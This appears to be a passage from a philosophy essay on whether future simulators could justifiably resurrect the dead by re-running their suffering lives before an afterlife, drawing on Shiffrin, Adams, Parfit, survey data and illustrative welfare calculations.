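Mogensen's discussion of Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" suggests an objection. Omelas is a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy room, and some of its citizens leave when they learn of her. Many readers sympathise with them. Mogensen thinks this is because the city wrongs the child, not because we believe no happiness could outweigh her misery. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that she lives in a distant country and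 that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her, except that saving her would destroy it. If he is right, examples like Omelas support a rule against using people rather than one against adding up their welfare.

Suppose the restriction to a single life is correct anyway. A re-run can satisfy it even if a copy is not the original person, because the simulated woman who feels the second fire is the same one who enjoys the afterlife. Compensation for the first fire satisfies the restriction only if the simulated woman is also the woman who died in 1850. If the simulators discard thirty-nine other women along the way, the happiness of the fortieth does not make up for anything that happened to them.

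A very long afterlife is also harder to regard as part of the same life. After half a million years, the woman might remember nothing of 1850 and be less like her earlier self than her sister was. If trading suffering for later happiness within a life is acceptable because the person who benefits remembers the pain and shares the sufferer's hopes, the later centuries would do little to compensate the woman in the fire. Schopenhauer would reject even the early centuries as compensation, since he wrote that his present well-being did not undo his previous sufferings, any more than the joy of thousands could undo one person's agony.

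### Balancing off an evil or defeating it

An evening with a dull play and an excellent dinner can still be good, but it would have been better without the play. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in "The Defeat of Good and Evil" (1968), called this balancing off, meaning that a good part of the whole is at least as good as the bad part is bad. He contrasted it with defeat, in which the bad part helps to make the whole good. Remorse hurts, which is bad in itself, but a man who has betrayed a friend is in a better state if he feels remorse than if he feels fine. We can still regret an evil that is only balanced off, but we can be thankful for one that is defeated.

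The philosopher and priest Marilyn McCord Adams applied this distinction to what she called horrendous evils in a 1989 paper and in her book *Horrendous Evils and the Goodness of God* (1999). An evil is horrendous if suffering or committing it gives a person reason to doubt that their life could be a great good to them on the whole. Her examples include torture that aims to destroy someone's personality, and slow death by starvation. She argued that to be good to the victims, God would have to defeat these horrors within each victim's own life, and that it would not be enough for the horrors to serve the beauty of the universe.

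Adams thought God could do this because he had suffered too. On her Christian account, a victim shares something with the crucified Christ, so even agony becomes part of a relationship with God, which is the greatest good a person can have. She thought victims would look back from heaven and not wish the horrors away.

Simulators have no such relationship to offer. A million pleasant years would balance off the fire, but the woman's life would still have been better without it. Cannell suggests that past suffering might make later joy feel greater, and Leibniz says that evil often helps us to savour good. But even if her burns made every later meal taste better, as hunger does, the extra pleasure would help to balance off the fire without making it any less bad.

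She might still defeat the first fire. In the afterlife, she could sit with others who had burned to death, and her understanding of what they went through might become central to a friendship or to her life's work. She would need to remember the fire for this, but unless a felt memory is essential, she would not need to burn again. In that case, the hope of defeating the first fire is no reason to re-run it.

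The second fire is harder to defeat because she doesn't choose it. In the re-run, she believes it is 1850 and her dress has caught fire. If she had chosen the fire, knowing it was the only way to see her sister again, her pain might be like that of someone who runs into a burning house to save a child, and she might be proud of it for a million years.

### Whether anyone would live their life again

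Philosophers have long asked people whether they would live their lives over again, usually to settle whether life is good. In *Theodicy* (1710), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that God had made the best possible world. He denied that evils outnumber goods, since illness is the exception and we fail to notice good health. He wrote that, leaving aside what we know of a life to come, few people at the point of death would refuse to take up life again with the same amount of good and evil, provided it was not the same kind, because they would want variety.

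His condition excludes a re-run. The woman of 1850 would go through exactly the same winters, birth and fire. She would not be bored, because she would not know it had all happened before. But someone who asked her beforehand could not promise her anything new until after her death.

Hume's character Demea expects the opposite answer. He says that if you ask your acquaintances whether they would relive the last ten or twenty years, they will say no, but that the next twenty will be better. Philo says miserable people stay alive because we are "terrified, not bribed" to go on existing. If he is right, Cannell cannot infer from people's wish to stay alive that they think their lives are worth having, let alone worth repeating.

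According to *Individual vs. World in Schopenhauer's Pessimism*, Schopenhauer argued from 1818 until his later works that lasting satisfaction is impossible and that lives full of suffering are not worth living. In *The World as Will and Representation*, he says that no sincere person in possession of his faculties would, at the end of his life, wish to go through it again, and that such a person would much rather not exist. In the second volume, he imagines knocking on graves and asking the dead whether they would like to rise, and says they would shake their heads.

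None of these writers offered paradise afterwards. Leibniz set the life to come aside. Demea says later in the dialogue that eternity will put right the evils of this life, but he does not include it in his question about the last twenty years. Another character, Cleanthes, rejects the remedy because nobody has evidence for it. Simulators would have evidence, since they would be running the afterlife. Demea's acquaintances refuse to relive the past but hope for a better future, and a re-run would give them that future if they relived the past first. Someone who refuses to repeat twenty years for nothing in return might well agree if a million good years followed.

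Turchin's phrase for accepting the repeated suffering, *amor fati*, comes from Friedrich Nietzsche. In a passage quoted in Scott Jenkins's *Time and Personal Identity in Nietzsche's Theory of Eternal Recurrence*, a demon tells you that you will have to live your life again innumerable times, with every pain and joy in the same order. Nietzsche asks whether you would curse the demon, or whether you have ever known a moment so good that you would call him a god. His question is harder than Turchin's because you would have to love your life as it was, pain included, to welcome the news, while Turchin's volunteers could hate every minute of the repeat and still agree to it for the happy afterlife that follows.

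### What people say in surveys

In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues divided 474 Americans into two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy or extremely unhappy. The happy people constantly felt something like falling in love, and the unhappy ones something like torture. On average, this group said 76% of the people must be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The other group imagined a world in which everybody was extremely happy part of the time and extremely unhappy the rest, and said people must be happy 75% of the time. Both groups therefore wanted about three times as much happiness as suffering. They required no more happiness when it belonged to different people than when the same people also suffered, contrary to the view that happiness can outweigh suffering only within a life.

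Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than love. To test this, Caviola and colleagues told another 278 people that the good and bad experiences were mild and equally intense, and that the people having them would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average answer fell to about 61%, or roughly one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. The most common answer was 51%, so many participants gave suffering no extra weight.

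At three to one, nine days of bliss would make up for the woman's three days of burns. Probably few participants would accept that trade for themselves. Another of the experiments, with 356 people, gives a further reason not to treat their answers as exact ratios. It used a scale from −100 for the worst suffering to +100 for the greatest bliss, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. When the choice was between mild happiness and extreme suffering, participants wanted 82% of people to be happy. In a population of 1,000, that would be 820 people at +1 and 180 at −100, for a total of −17,180, so a classical utilitarian would call that world terrible. When the choice was between extreme happiness and mild suffering, participants still wanted 62% to be happy, although 1% would be enough for a positive total. They apparently wanted a comfortable majority to be happy and adjusted its size only modestly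 for intensity.

People's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a pilot for the same research, 172 people considered a button that would create a new world containing ten people who generally suffer. They said how many generally happy people the world would also need before they would push it. The median answer was 1,000, or a hundred happy people for each one who suffers. Another 157 participants rated how adding one person would change a world of a million neutral people. They thought an extremely happy person would improve it about as much as an extremely unhappy one would make it worse. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the paper for the Unjournal, had only weak confidence in that symmetry, because he expects people's views to depend on which populations they are choosing between.

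People are even more reluctant when they would cause the pain themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe a small pilot study by Rozin and Royzman (2001), in which 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and somebody else ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it. The least pleasure that would have changed anyone's mind was 800 minutes, close to the ratio of 720 to one implied by Philo's hour and month. When the pleasure went to more people instead of lasting longer, all but one said that no number of people would be enough. But in both versions the pain and the pleasure went to different people, so some may have refused because the trade seemed unfair, not because the pain was so bad.

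In their first experiment, Caviola and colleagues also asked whether people would relive the worst day of their lives in order to relive the happiest, which was the closest question to a re-run. Men were more willing than women. Less willing people tended to require more happiness in the imagined world, but the correlation was weak (−0.11). The comparison with a re-run is limited because a person's worst day may have been a funeral, and the reward was a single day rather than an afterlife.

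People's answers may also depend on how comfortable they are when asked. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* notes that somebody sitting at a computer might accept a day of torture for ten extra happy years, but judge differently while being tortured. It suggests finding out what past victims of torture think about such trades. For the woman of 1850, the best people to ask would be survivors of severe burns, who know roughly what she would be agreeing to, although, unlike her, they survived.

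### Rescues and gifts

Even if the afterlife would leave the woman better off overall, the simulators might still wrong her by burning her without her permission. In "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin distinguishes between harming people to save them from a greater harm and harming them to give them a pure benefit. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to drag him out of danger, but not to give him a better memory or a fortune.

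In Shiffrin's best-known example, a rich man cannot visit or contact the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He wants to share his wealth, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man may admit that he is better off with the gold and the broken arm than with neither. Shiffrin thinks the donor has still wronged him and owes him an apology and compensation for the injury.

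Resurrection seems more like the gold than the rescue in one respect, since the dead are in no pain and nothing is getting worse for them. But many philosophers think that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would have had, and Shiffrin herself counts death as a harm. If a copy of the woman is the woman, the simulators could claim to be rescuing her from that harm.

This claim covers only part of the afterlife. If she died at thirty, would otherwise have lived to sixty-five, and were given an afterlife of a million years, the first thirty-five would restore the years she lost in the fire. The other 999,965 would be an extra benefit. Under Shiffrin's distinction, only the first thirty-five could help justify hurting her without her consent. The simulators would therefore have a better case for re-running people who died young than for re-running a man who died in his sleep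 at ninety after a hard life, even though his happy afterlife would be just as long.

It is doubtful that even restoring the woman's thirty-five lost years would count as a rescue. The man with the broken arm would have been worse off if the rescuer had left him alone, but the woman has already lost her years, and the simulators would be hurting her now to make up for an old loss. If the copy is not the original woman, she has no such loss to make up for, and the simulators are creating someone new, which is the case Shiffrin was writing about.

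She uses the gold to question the common view that having a child is innocent as long as the child will be glad to exist. She gives several reasons to doubt that parents can rely on the consent a child would have given. The child would have suffered no great harm by not being born. The harms of life may be severe, and nobody can escape them without great sacrifice. And the parents know nothing about the particular person they would be consenting for. She does not conclude, however, that people should stop having children.

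Simulators know more than parents about the last point, at least for someone who left diaries or told friends what she thought of living again. But they are in a worse position on the harms, because they know from the parish register that the person will burn, whereas parents hope their child never will.

One could object that Shiffrin draws the line too strictly. Parents make a child practise the piano and take her skiing for mostly pure benefits, even though she may break a leg. But they take only a small risk of an injury that will heal, and they can stop if she says she hates it. A large enough benefit might justify more than this, but it is hard to see how it could justify certain agony for a person who would have refused.

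### People who would refuse

Consent would answer Shiffrin's objection, but the simulators cannot easily get it. They cannot ask the woman of 1850 without her mind, which they do not have until they have run her life. If they asked her afterwards, she might be glad, but that would not show she had agreed, just as the islander's delight with his gold would not show that he had. They also cannot let her withdraw, as patients normally can. She will certainly beg for the pain to stop, and the simulators will ignore her because the simulation has to match the register.

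Her religion does not settle the matter either. She probably hoped for a life after death, but Turchin concedes that most people do not expect immortality to mean living their life again and then waking in a completely different world.

He suggests treating the wish for resurrection as one of the settings of a simulated mind, so that the AI never runs minds that don't want to be resurrected. This would work if the AI could tell in advance which minds those are. It could for people alive today, because they can leave instructions. For the woman, it would have to guess from two letters, and Schopenhauer and Cannell would make very different guesses. Doctors presume that an unconscious patient wants to live partly because nearly everybody does, but nobody knows whether nearly everybody would choose a re-run.

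Turchin would replace people known to object with unconscious characters. This fully respects their refusal if the characters feel nothing. A shopkeeper who sold the woman thread twice a year would be easy to replace, but a character who could share her bed and quarrel with her for ten years might have to model her husband so closely that it felt what he would have felt. She would also learn when she woke in the afterlife that her husband was not coming and had never been in her simulated life.

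The proposal also undermines the case for making anyone else suffer. If an unconscious character can take a husband's place for ten years without spoiling the history, one can surely take his wife's place for three days. The simulators would then need to explain why anyone should have to feel their worst pain just because they forgot to object.

In extreme cases, Turchin would split the person and switch off the part that wants to die. He is right that people often have conflicting wishes about dying, as when a woman takes an overdose and then calls an ambulance.

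But the simulators could get agreement from anybody by splitting off the part that wants to live and asking only that part, so its agreement isn't the whole person's consent. That part might also be a poor likeness of the person who died. If a man's despair ran through his marriage, his letters and his religious doubts, removing it would remove much of what the simulators were trying to recover. And if each half is complex enough to count as a person, the simulators will also have created someone whose only wish was not to exist.

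Many refusals also don't fit the split. The woman of 1850 might love life, long to see her sister again, and still refuse to burn for three days. No part of her wants to die, so the simulators could only switch off her fear of the fire.

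## Comparing the welfare each course would produce

A civilization able to recreate the dead would have at least five choices. It could leave them alone. It could re-run their lives, pain included, and add an afterlife, or do the same with the worst pain reduced. It could work out their minds directly and recreate them without a re-run. Or it could use the same computers to create new happy people. How much good each choice would do depends partly on who the dead are, and about half of them died before adulthood.

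### Who would come back

Nobody counted most of the people who have ever lived, so demographers estimate the total from population sizes and birth rates at various dates. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates about 117 billion births by 2022. About 8 billion of those people were still alive, which leaves 109 billion dead. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) estimates 66 billion births, with a likely range of 55 to 82 billion, which leaves about 57 billion dead.

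The estimates differ mainly because they assume different lifespans. When a population barely grows, births roughly match deaths, so the yearly birth rate is about one divided by life expectancy. The Population Reference Bureau thinks people lived only 10 to 12 years on average for most of history, which requires at least 80 births a year for every 1,000 people. Random Lives found no documented population whose lives stayed that short. It uses 24 years for farming societies, partly because census papyri from Roman Egypt suggest 20 to 25, and this requires only 42 births. The lower estimate of births seems better supported, but neither is precise. In Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, two ways of adding up one older set of population figures give 93 billion and more than 140 billion people.

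The disagreement matters less than it might seem from the headcounts, because simulators would have a similar amount of life to re-run under either estimate. The higher estimate includes twice as many births before 1800 as the lower one, but those people lived about 1.45 trillion years in total, compared with 1.2 trillion. Both estimates start from similar populations, so the extra people in the higher one mostly died very young.

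Children make up a large share of the dead. According to Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019), about half of all children historically died before 15, and 27% of newborns died in their first year. The rates were much the same in ancient Rome, medieval Japan and hunter-gatherer societies. Today about 4% of children die before 15. At the historical rate, a little over 50 billion of the people born before 1850 died as children, or about 25 billion on the lower estimate of births.

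A baby who died at two weeks left no letters and had no wishes about living again. Re-running her life would take two weeks, and nearly everything that might have made her a particular person would come afterwards. On Cannell's view of identity, simulators could probably skip the re-run and raise a child with her genes in the afterlife. But they would seldom have her genes, because children's small bones decay faster than adults'. If they knew only her parents' genes, they would have to choose among more than 70 trillion possible children. For more than a quarter of the dead, recreating the person may be hard to distinguish from creating a new one.

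Re-running the parents' lives would also make them bury their children again. In one Bavarian village that Our World in Data describes, married women in the eighteenth century had an average of 5.6 children, of whom 2.8 died before age 15.

Simulators could avoid most of this by starting late. Turchin suggests 1900 as one possible starting date. That would bring back only about 6 billion people, or one in eighteen of the dead, by the Population Reference Bureau's figures. It would leave out nearly all the slaves, famine victims and dead infants whose lives make the best case for compensation.

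### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that simulators have enough computing power to give each person 1,000 simulated years, and that each year of the afterlife is worth +1. Re-running a past life takes 30 years and includes agony worth −10, and its other good and bad days cancel out. Thirty years is a reasonable round figure, since Our World in Data's *It's not just about child mortality, life expectancy improved at all ages* puts life expectancy between 30 and 40 in the centuries before modern improvements in health.

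If the first run matches the evidence, the recreated person has 970 years of afterlife. Subtracting 10 for the agony leaves 960. A new happy person needs no re-run and gets all 1,000 years. The re-run is therefore the better choice only if the dead person counts more than 1,000/960, or about 1.04, times as much as the new one. This ratio is the premium on the dead person.

If the simulators need ten runs and delete the nine that fail, the runs take 300 years and contain agony worth −100. The total is 600, and the premium rises to 1.67. With 10,000 years of computing instead of 1,000, the total after ten runs is 9,600 and the premium falls to 1.04, provided that the woman's later years are as good for her as her early ones.

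Blunting the pain of a single run removes the 10 units of agony and yields 970. Blunting all ten runs raises the total only from 600 to 700, because the repeated runs reduce welfare more through lost afterlife than through pain. Recreating somebody without a re-run yields nearly 1,000, minus whatever is lost to the computing the simulators need to work out the mind. Leaving the dead alone yields nothing if the computers go unused.

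In general, if simulators have T years of computing for each person and need k runs, each with agony worth −a, the total is T − k(30 + a), and the premium is T divided by that total. The table gives the premium for different amounts of agony.

| Agony in each run | One run, 1,000 years | Ten runs, 1,000 years | Ten runs, 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.03 |
| −10 | 1.04 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
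| −50 | 1.09 | 5.00 | 1.09 |
| −100 | 1.15 | No premium is enough | 1.15 |
| −500 | 2.13 | No premium is enough | 2.13 |
| −1,000 | No premium is enough | No premium is enough | No premium is enough |

If the total is negative, giving more weight to the dead person's welfare lowers the total further. At −10, the total becomes negative after 25 runs on a budget of 1,000 years.

Hume's character Philo would give the fire a value of roughly −10. At his rate of a month of contentment for an hour of pain, the woman's 72 hours of burns are worth −6, which leaves −4 for the rest of her hardships. Someone who thinks it takes a trillion years of bliss to outweigh one second of burning would give a value far below the one in the bottom row.

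The first and last columns are the same because ten times the computing exactly makes up for ten times the runs. If only one life in 1,000 matched the evidence, simulators would need a million years per person to get the premium back to 1.04. Checking each life at ages 10, 20 and 30 would cut the running time to about 300 years, the same as ten full runs.

The calculation assumes that the simulators delete the women in the nine failed runs and give them no afterlife. Suppose the simulators instead give all ten women an afterlife, as they probably should. Each woman then gets 70 of the remaining 700 years, or 60 after subtracting her agony. The total is still 600, but only 60 of it belongs to the woman they wanted to bring back, and 540 belongs to the other nine. She would have to supply the remaining 460 from her 60, so the premium on her would be about 7.7.

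The result also depends on whether the woman who comes back is the woman who died. If there is a one in a hundred chance that she is, the real woman must count about 5.2 times as much as a new person to justify one run, and about 68 times as much to justify ten. With only two letters and a parish entry to work from, the chance would be far lower than one in a hundred.

### Worlds forgone

Pearce argues in HedWeb's *Objections* that the same computers could run happier worlds instead. Unless simulators have infinite computing power, every simulation they run uses resources that could have run another.

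The illustration understates the case for creating new people because it gives everyone the same happiness per year. *Righting past wrongs by recovering past lives via simulation* warns of immense opportunity costs if future minds could have much better experiences than recreated ones. If a mind designed for happiness gets +2 from each year, a new person's total is 2,000, and the premium on the dead rises to 2.08 for one run and 3.33 for ten. If it gets +10, the premium for one run is 10.4. The happiness that engineers can give new minds could therefore matter much more than the agony in the re-run.

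The same writer expects people whose pasts had made them unhappy to choose to change. That would narrow the gap, but a woman who altered herself until she was as happy as a mind designed for bliss might have little in common with the woman of 1850. In his own statement of the objection, Turchin says that many of the dead would be badly adapted to the future and that simulators would have to change most of their traits in an expensive rehabilitation.

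Finding the dead could take even more computing. In the LessWrong discussion *One future civilization could perhaps create huge numbers of simulations*, a critic of resurrection suggests that recovering a long-dead mind might take 1,000 times as much work as making a new one. If designing a new mind used one year of the computing budget, recovering an old one would use the whole 1,000-year budget and leave nothing for the afterlife. With a budget of 10,000 years, the premium would be about 1.11 even without a re-run.

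A defender of resurrection in that discussion sets a lower standard, under which only the opinions of people who knew the dead person count in deciding whether a recreation is the right person. That makes the search much easier. But nobody alive knew the woman of 1850, and her sister could judge only after being recreated from the same simulation. The sister would then remember the simulated woman and recognise her at once, even if neither of them resembled the original women.

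Still, the project might use only a tiny part of a rich civilization's resources. Even at Bostrom's highest estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, his planet-sized computer could simulate 1,000 years of life for each of 109 billion people in less than a thousandth of a second. It could then use the same computing power to simulate new people.

Resurrecting 109 billion people in one run, at 40 units each, would still forgo 4.4 trillion happy years, and on the total view those years matter however small a share of the whole they are. But few of us think we must always put everything we own to its best use. A man may spend his savings on his own daughter's education even when the money would do more good for a stranger's child. If every citizen of the future has a share of the computing power, a grandson could reasonably use his to bring back his grandfather instead of creating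 someone a little happier.

That permission covers the happy years he forgoes but does not obviously cover the pain. Pearce's argument about forgone worlds therefore seems weaker than his argument about recreated suffering, except against someone who wants to maximise total happiness.

### New people or the dead

Cannell's argument depends on resurrecting particular dead people being worth more than creating new people, and two commenters under *Resurrection through simulation* disagreed about whether it is. One would rather create people who never suffer. The other answers that creating people from scratch is morally much worse than resurrecting those who have already lived, even if the resurrection involves some suffering.

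The defender thinks the critic relies on an "Impersonal Total Principle", according to which only the total of good and bad experiences matters, not who has them. Parfit considered such a principle when he discussed the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman will have a sick child if she conceives now and a healthy one if she waits. Waiting does nothing for the sick child, because the healthy one would be somebody else. Most of us still think she should wait, and adding up welfare explains why.

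According to the defender, the principle gives wrong answers almost everywhere else. Suppose the woman can have either one healthy child, whose life would be worth 80, or sick triplets, whose lives would be worth 50 each. The triplets have the larger total, but most people would think it worse to choose them. The principle also seems to permit killing someone if an equally happy person takes their place. And it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of very happy people.

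These are serious objections to the total view, but they don't show that the dead should come before new people. The defender proposes to replace it with a principle on which a smaller population with more welfare per person is usually better. On that principle, the new person in the illustration still comes first, with a welfare of 1,000 compared with the dead person's 960.

The objection about killing is more relevant. The critic replies that even on the total view, we have good reason not to treat living people as replaceable, because everyone would be terrified of being killed at any moment. The defender agrees but thinks killing and replacing someone is also wrong in itself. Neither point settles what to do about someone who is already dead, because leaving her dead frightens nobody and takes nothing from her that she still has. Parents who lose a child and have another have not wronged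 the first, even if they could have spent the money on preserving the first child's brain.

The defender favours the dead because they think personal identity matters. They agree with the critic that a person consists only of memories, personality and similar connections between experiences. But they conclude that these connections are what they cared about all along, so it can be better to create experiences with the right connections even if this means less happiness or some added suffering. The critic finds this arbitrary. The defender replies that anyone can make a value sound arbitrary in this way, for example by asking why we should prefer pleasure to pain when both are only brain states.

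That reply is fair, but it does not fully justify resurrection. A new person's thousand years would also be full of memories and lasting attachments. The recreated woman would have these too, plus a connection to someone who lived in 1850. The defender still has to show why continuing an interrupted life is worth more than starting a new one whose years would be just as well connected.

The critic holds that the recreated woman's mind and the new person's mind would both be new. The defender says that if we think of time as another dimension, the woman does exist, in our past, whereas the new person exists nowhere. The critic also argues that in a large enough universe every possible mind has existed somewhere, so having existed before cannot give anyone priority. The defender replies that we reasonably ignore people who have no causal connection to us. For example, a town deciding whether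 to pave over a forest consults the people who live nearby, not distant aliens who happen to love forests.

The defender seems right that the dead differ from merely possible people. The fire cut short the plans of the woman of 1850, while nobody's plans fail when simulators do not create a new person. This gives her some claim to a second life, but it doesn't establish whether that claim is worth a premium of 1.04, 1.67 or 7.7.

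The critic's position also has a gap. In the same thread, they say they lean strongly towards negative utilitarianism, the view that we should reduce suffering and that happiness does not make up for it. That view is a good reason not to re-run anyone's pain, but it gives no reason to create happy people, since nobody suffers if the computers sit idle. Someone who accepts it should be content not to recreate the dead.

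Neither persuaded the other, and they ended by agreeing that they probably had different basic intuitions.

Turchin's reply about the sick suggests how large a premium people accept in practice. Suppose that a treatment would give a patient ten more years, and that the same money would pay a surrogate mother to bear a healthy child who would live for eighty. Most of us would treat the patient, and anyone who would is counting each year of an existing person's life at least eight times as much as a year of a new person's. A premium of 1.67 is modest by comparison, and even 7.7 is slightly below eight.

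But we treat the patient partly because he is alive, wants to go on living, and will be afraid and in pain if we refuse. Someone who died in 1850 has only the wish he had while alive. We can also be certain that the person who benefits from the treatment will be the patient himself. If it might be someone else, his claim on the money would be much weaker.

A premium of 4% or even 67% therefore seems reasonable for a man who left detailed records, wanted to come back on these terms and has living relatives who miss him. It is much harder to defend for the woman of 1850, who left two letters, or for most of the dead, who left even less, because the simulators cannot work out from so little which of countless possible people to give it to.

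A premium alone also never makes a full re-run the best choice. It applies equally if simulators blunt the woman's pain or recreate her without a re-run, and both of those courses have higher welfare totals. A full re-run can be the best choice only if it brings back someone more like the original than the other two courses do.

### Whether person-affecting views cover the dead

On the person-affecting view, what matters is how particular people fare, and making new happy people is not in itself a gain. The philosopher Jan Narveson says we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. The new person's 1,000 years then give the simulators no reason to create her, so the welfare of the woman of 1850 needs no extra weight to outweigh them. But for the view to favour recreating the woman of 1850, she must be one of the people whose welfare counts.

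That depends on which people the view includes. If it includes only those alive when the simulators decide, it leaves out both the dead and the people the simulators might create. Resurrection would then count as a gain only for the living, such as a grandson who gets his grandfather back. But this version has the ugly consequence that a bomb hidden under a school and set to go off in a hundred years would hurt nobody whose welfare counts.

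A better version includes everyone who exists at some time regardless of what we decide. It includes the woman of 1850, who lived whether or not anybody recreates her, but not the new person, who will exist only if the simulators choose to create her.

If a recreated woman is the original, her life would grow from about 30 years to about 1,000, and it is hard to deny that this could be good for her. The ancient philosopher Epicurus argued that nothing is good or bad for the dead because they no longer exist, but his argument is about people who stay dead. A recreated woman would be alive when she received the benefit, much like a patient whom doctors revive after her heart has stopped.

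The comparison then depends on whether the recreated woman is the same person who died. If she is not, the simulators have only made someone new, and on the person-affecting view, her happiness was no reason to create her. Most people who hold this view also think it is wrong to create someone who will suffer, and some of them would count her agony against the re-run even if she is happy on the whole.

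Under that stricter rule, suppose q is the chance that the recreated woman is the original. One run gains 960 if she is and loses 10 if she is not, so it is worthwhile only if q is above about 1%. If simulators need ten runs and delete nine women, those nine lose 90 in total whether or not the tenth is the original. The tenth gains 690 if she is and loses 10 if she is not, so q must be above about 14%. Simulators might reach that for someone who left a huge amount of evidence. For people who left only a name in a register, or nothing at all, q is practically zero, so the person-affecting view covers them in principle but gives almost no reason to attempt a re-run.

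This view also gives simulators a worrying reason to prefer a faithful re-run. If only the original woman's benefit counts, and a copy that is 90% like her gives her 90% of the benefit, small losses of fidelity matter a great deal. A full re-run yields 960 and a blunted one yields 970, so blunting is worse for her if it makes the copy more than about 1% less like her. If working out a mind directly takes ten years of computing and yields 990, it is worse for her than a full re-run if it makes the copy more than about 3% less like her.

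If agony is worth −100 instead of −10, the full re-run yields only 870, and blunting could reduce the likeness by up to 10% before it became the worse choice. The simulators of the woman of 1850 are already guessing at most of her life, so blunting three days of pain would probably reduce the likeness by much less than 1%. By this calculation, a full re-run is most likely to be the better choice for people who were in pain for most of their lives, who would also suffer the most agony in it.

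### How the five courses rank

The order depends on a few assumptions. Each course has the same total as before, with 990 for recreating someone without a re-run, if a recreated person is the original, one run is enough, blunting prevents agony, and working out a mind without a re-run takes ten years of computing.

On the total view, only these totals matter, so creating new people ranks first and leaving the dead alone ranks last. The first four courses differ by only 4%, and each is much better than doing nothing. A total utilitarian should therefore care much more about whether the simulators use the computers at all than about which of the four courses they choose, as long as the agony is no worse than −10 and the simulators do not need many runs.

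On the lexical view, a full re-run comes last because it is the only course that adds extreme suffering. If one in a hundred of the dead died in agony as bad as the woman's, re-running everybody would add about a billion such deaths. Happiness affects only the ranking of the other four courses. Someone who thinks happiness has no positive value would rank those four equal, but would probably prefer to leave the dead alone in case blunting failed.

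Someone who gives priority to the worst off wants to improve the lives that have gone worst. If the first life of the woman of 1850 was also worth −10, she stays at −10 whether simulators leave her alone or create a happy stranger instead. A full re-run raises her lifetime total to 950, a blunted one to 960, and recreation without a re-run to 980. But if simulators delete nine women to get her back, the re-run raises one person from −10 and leaves nine more people at −10, which seems worse than leaving her alone.

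This view can also apply to moments instead of whole lives. A full re-run would then rank last, as it does on the lexical view, because it would repeat the worst moments in history, including the woman's second night of burning. But whole lives seem the better measure for compensation, since the purpose of compensation is to make the victim's life go well in the end.

| Moral view | The five courses, best first | What would change the order |
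|---|---|---|
| Total | 1. New happy people<br>2. Recreation without a re-run<br>3. Blunted re-run<br>4. Full re-run<br>5. Leaving the dead alone | A premium above 1.04 would put all three ways of recreating the dead ahead of new people. Agony worse than −970 would put a full re-run last. |
| Person-affecting, with the dead included | 1. Recreation without a re-run<br>2. Blunted re-run<br>3. Full re-run<br>4. New happy people and leaving the dead alone, tied | If gentler methods lost more than a few per cent of the likeness, a full re-run could come first. If the copy were not the original, no way of recreating her would be a gain. |
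| Lexical | 1. New happy people<br>2. Recreation without a re-run<br>3. Blunted re-run<br>4. Leaving the dead alone<br>5. Full re-run | If blunting failed to prevent agony, the blunted re-run would fall below leaving the dead alone. |
| Worst-off-first, judged by whole lives | 1. Recreation without a re-run<br>2. Blunted re-run<br>3. Full re-run<br>4. New happy people and leaving the dead alone, tied | If simulators deleted people from failed runs, a full re-run would come last. |
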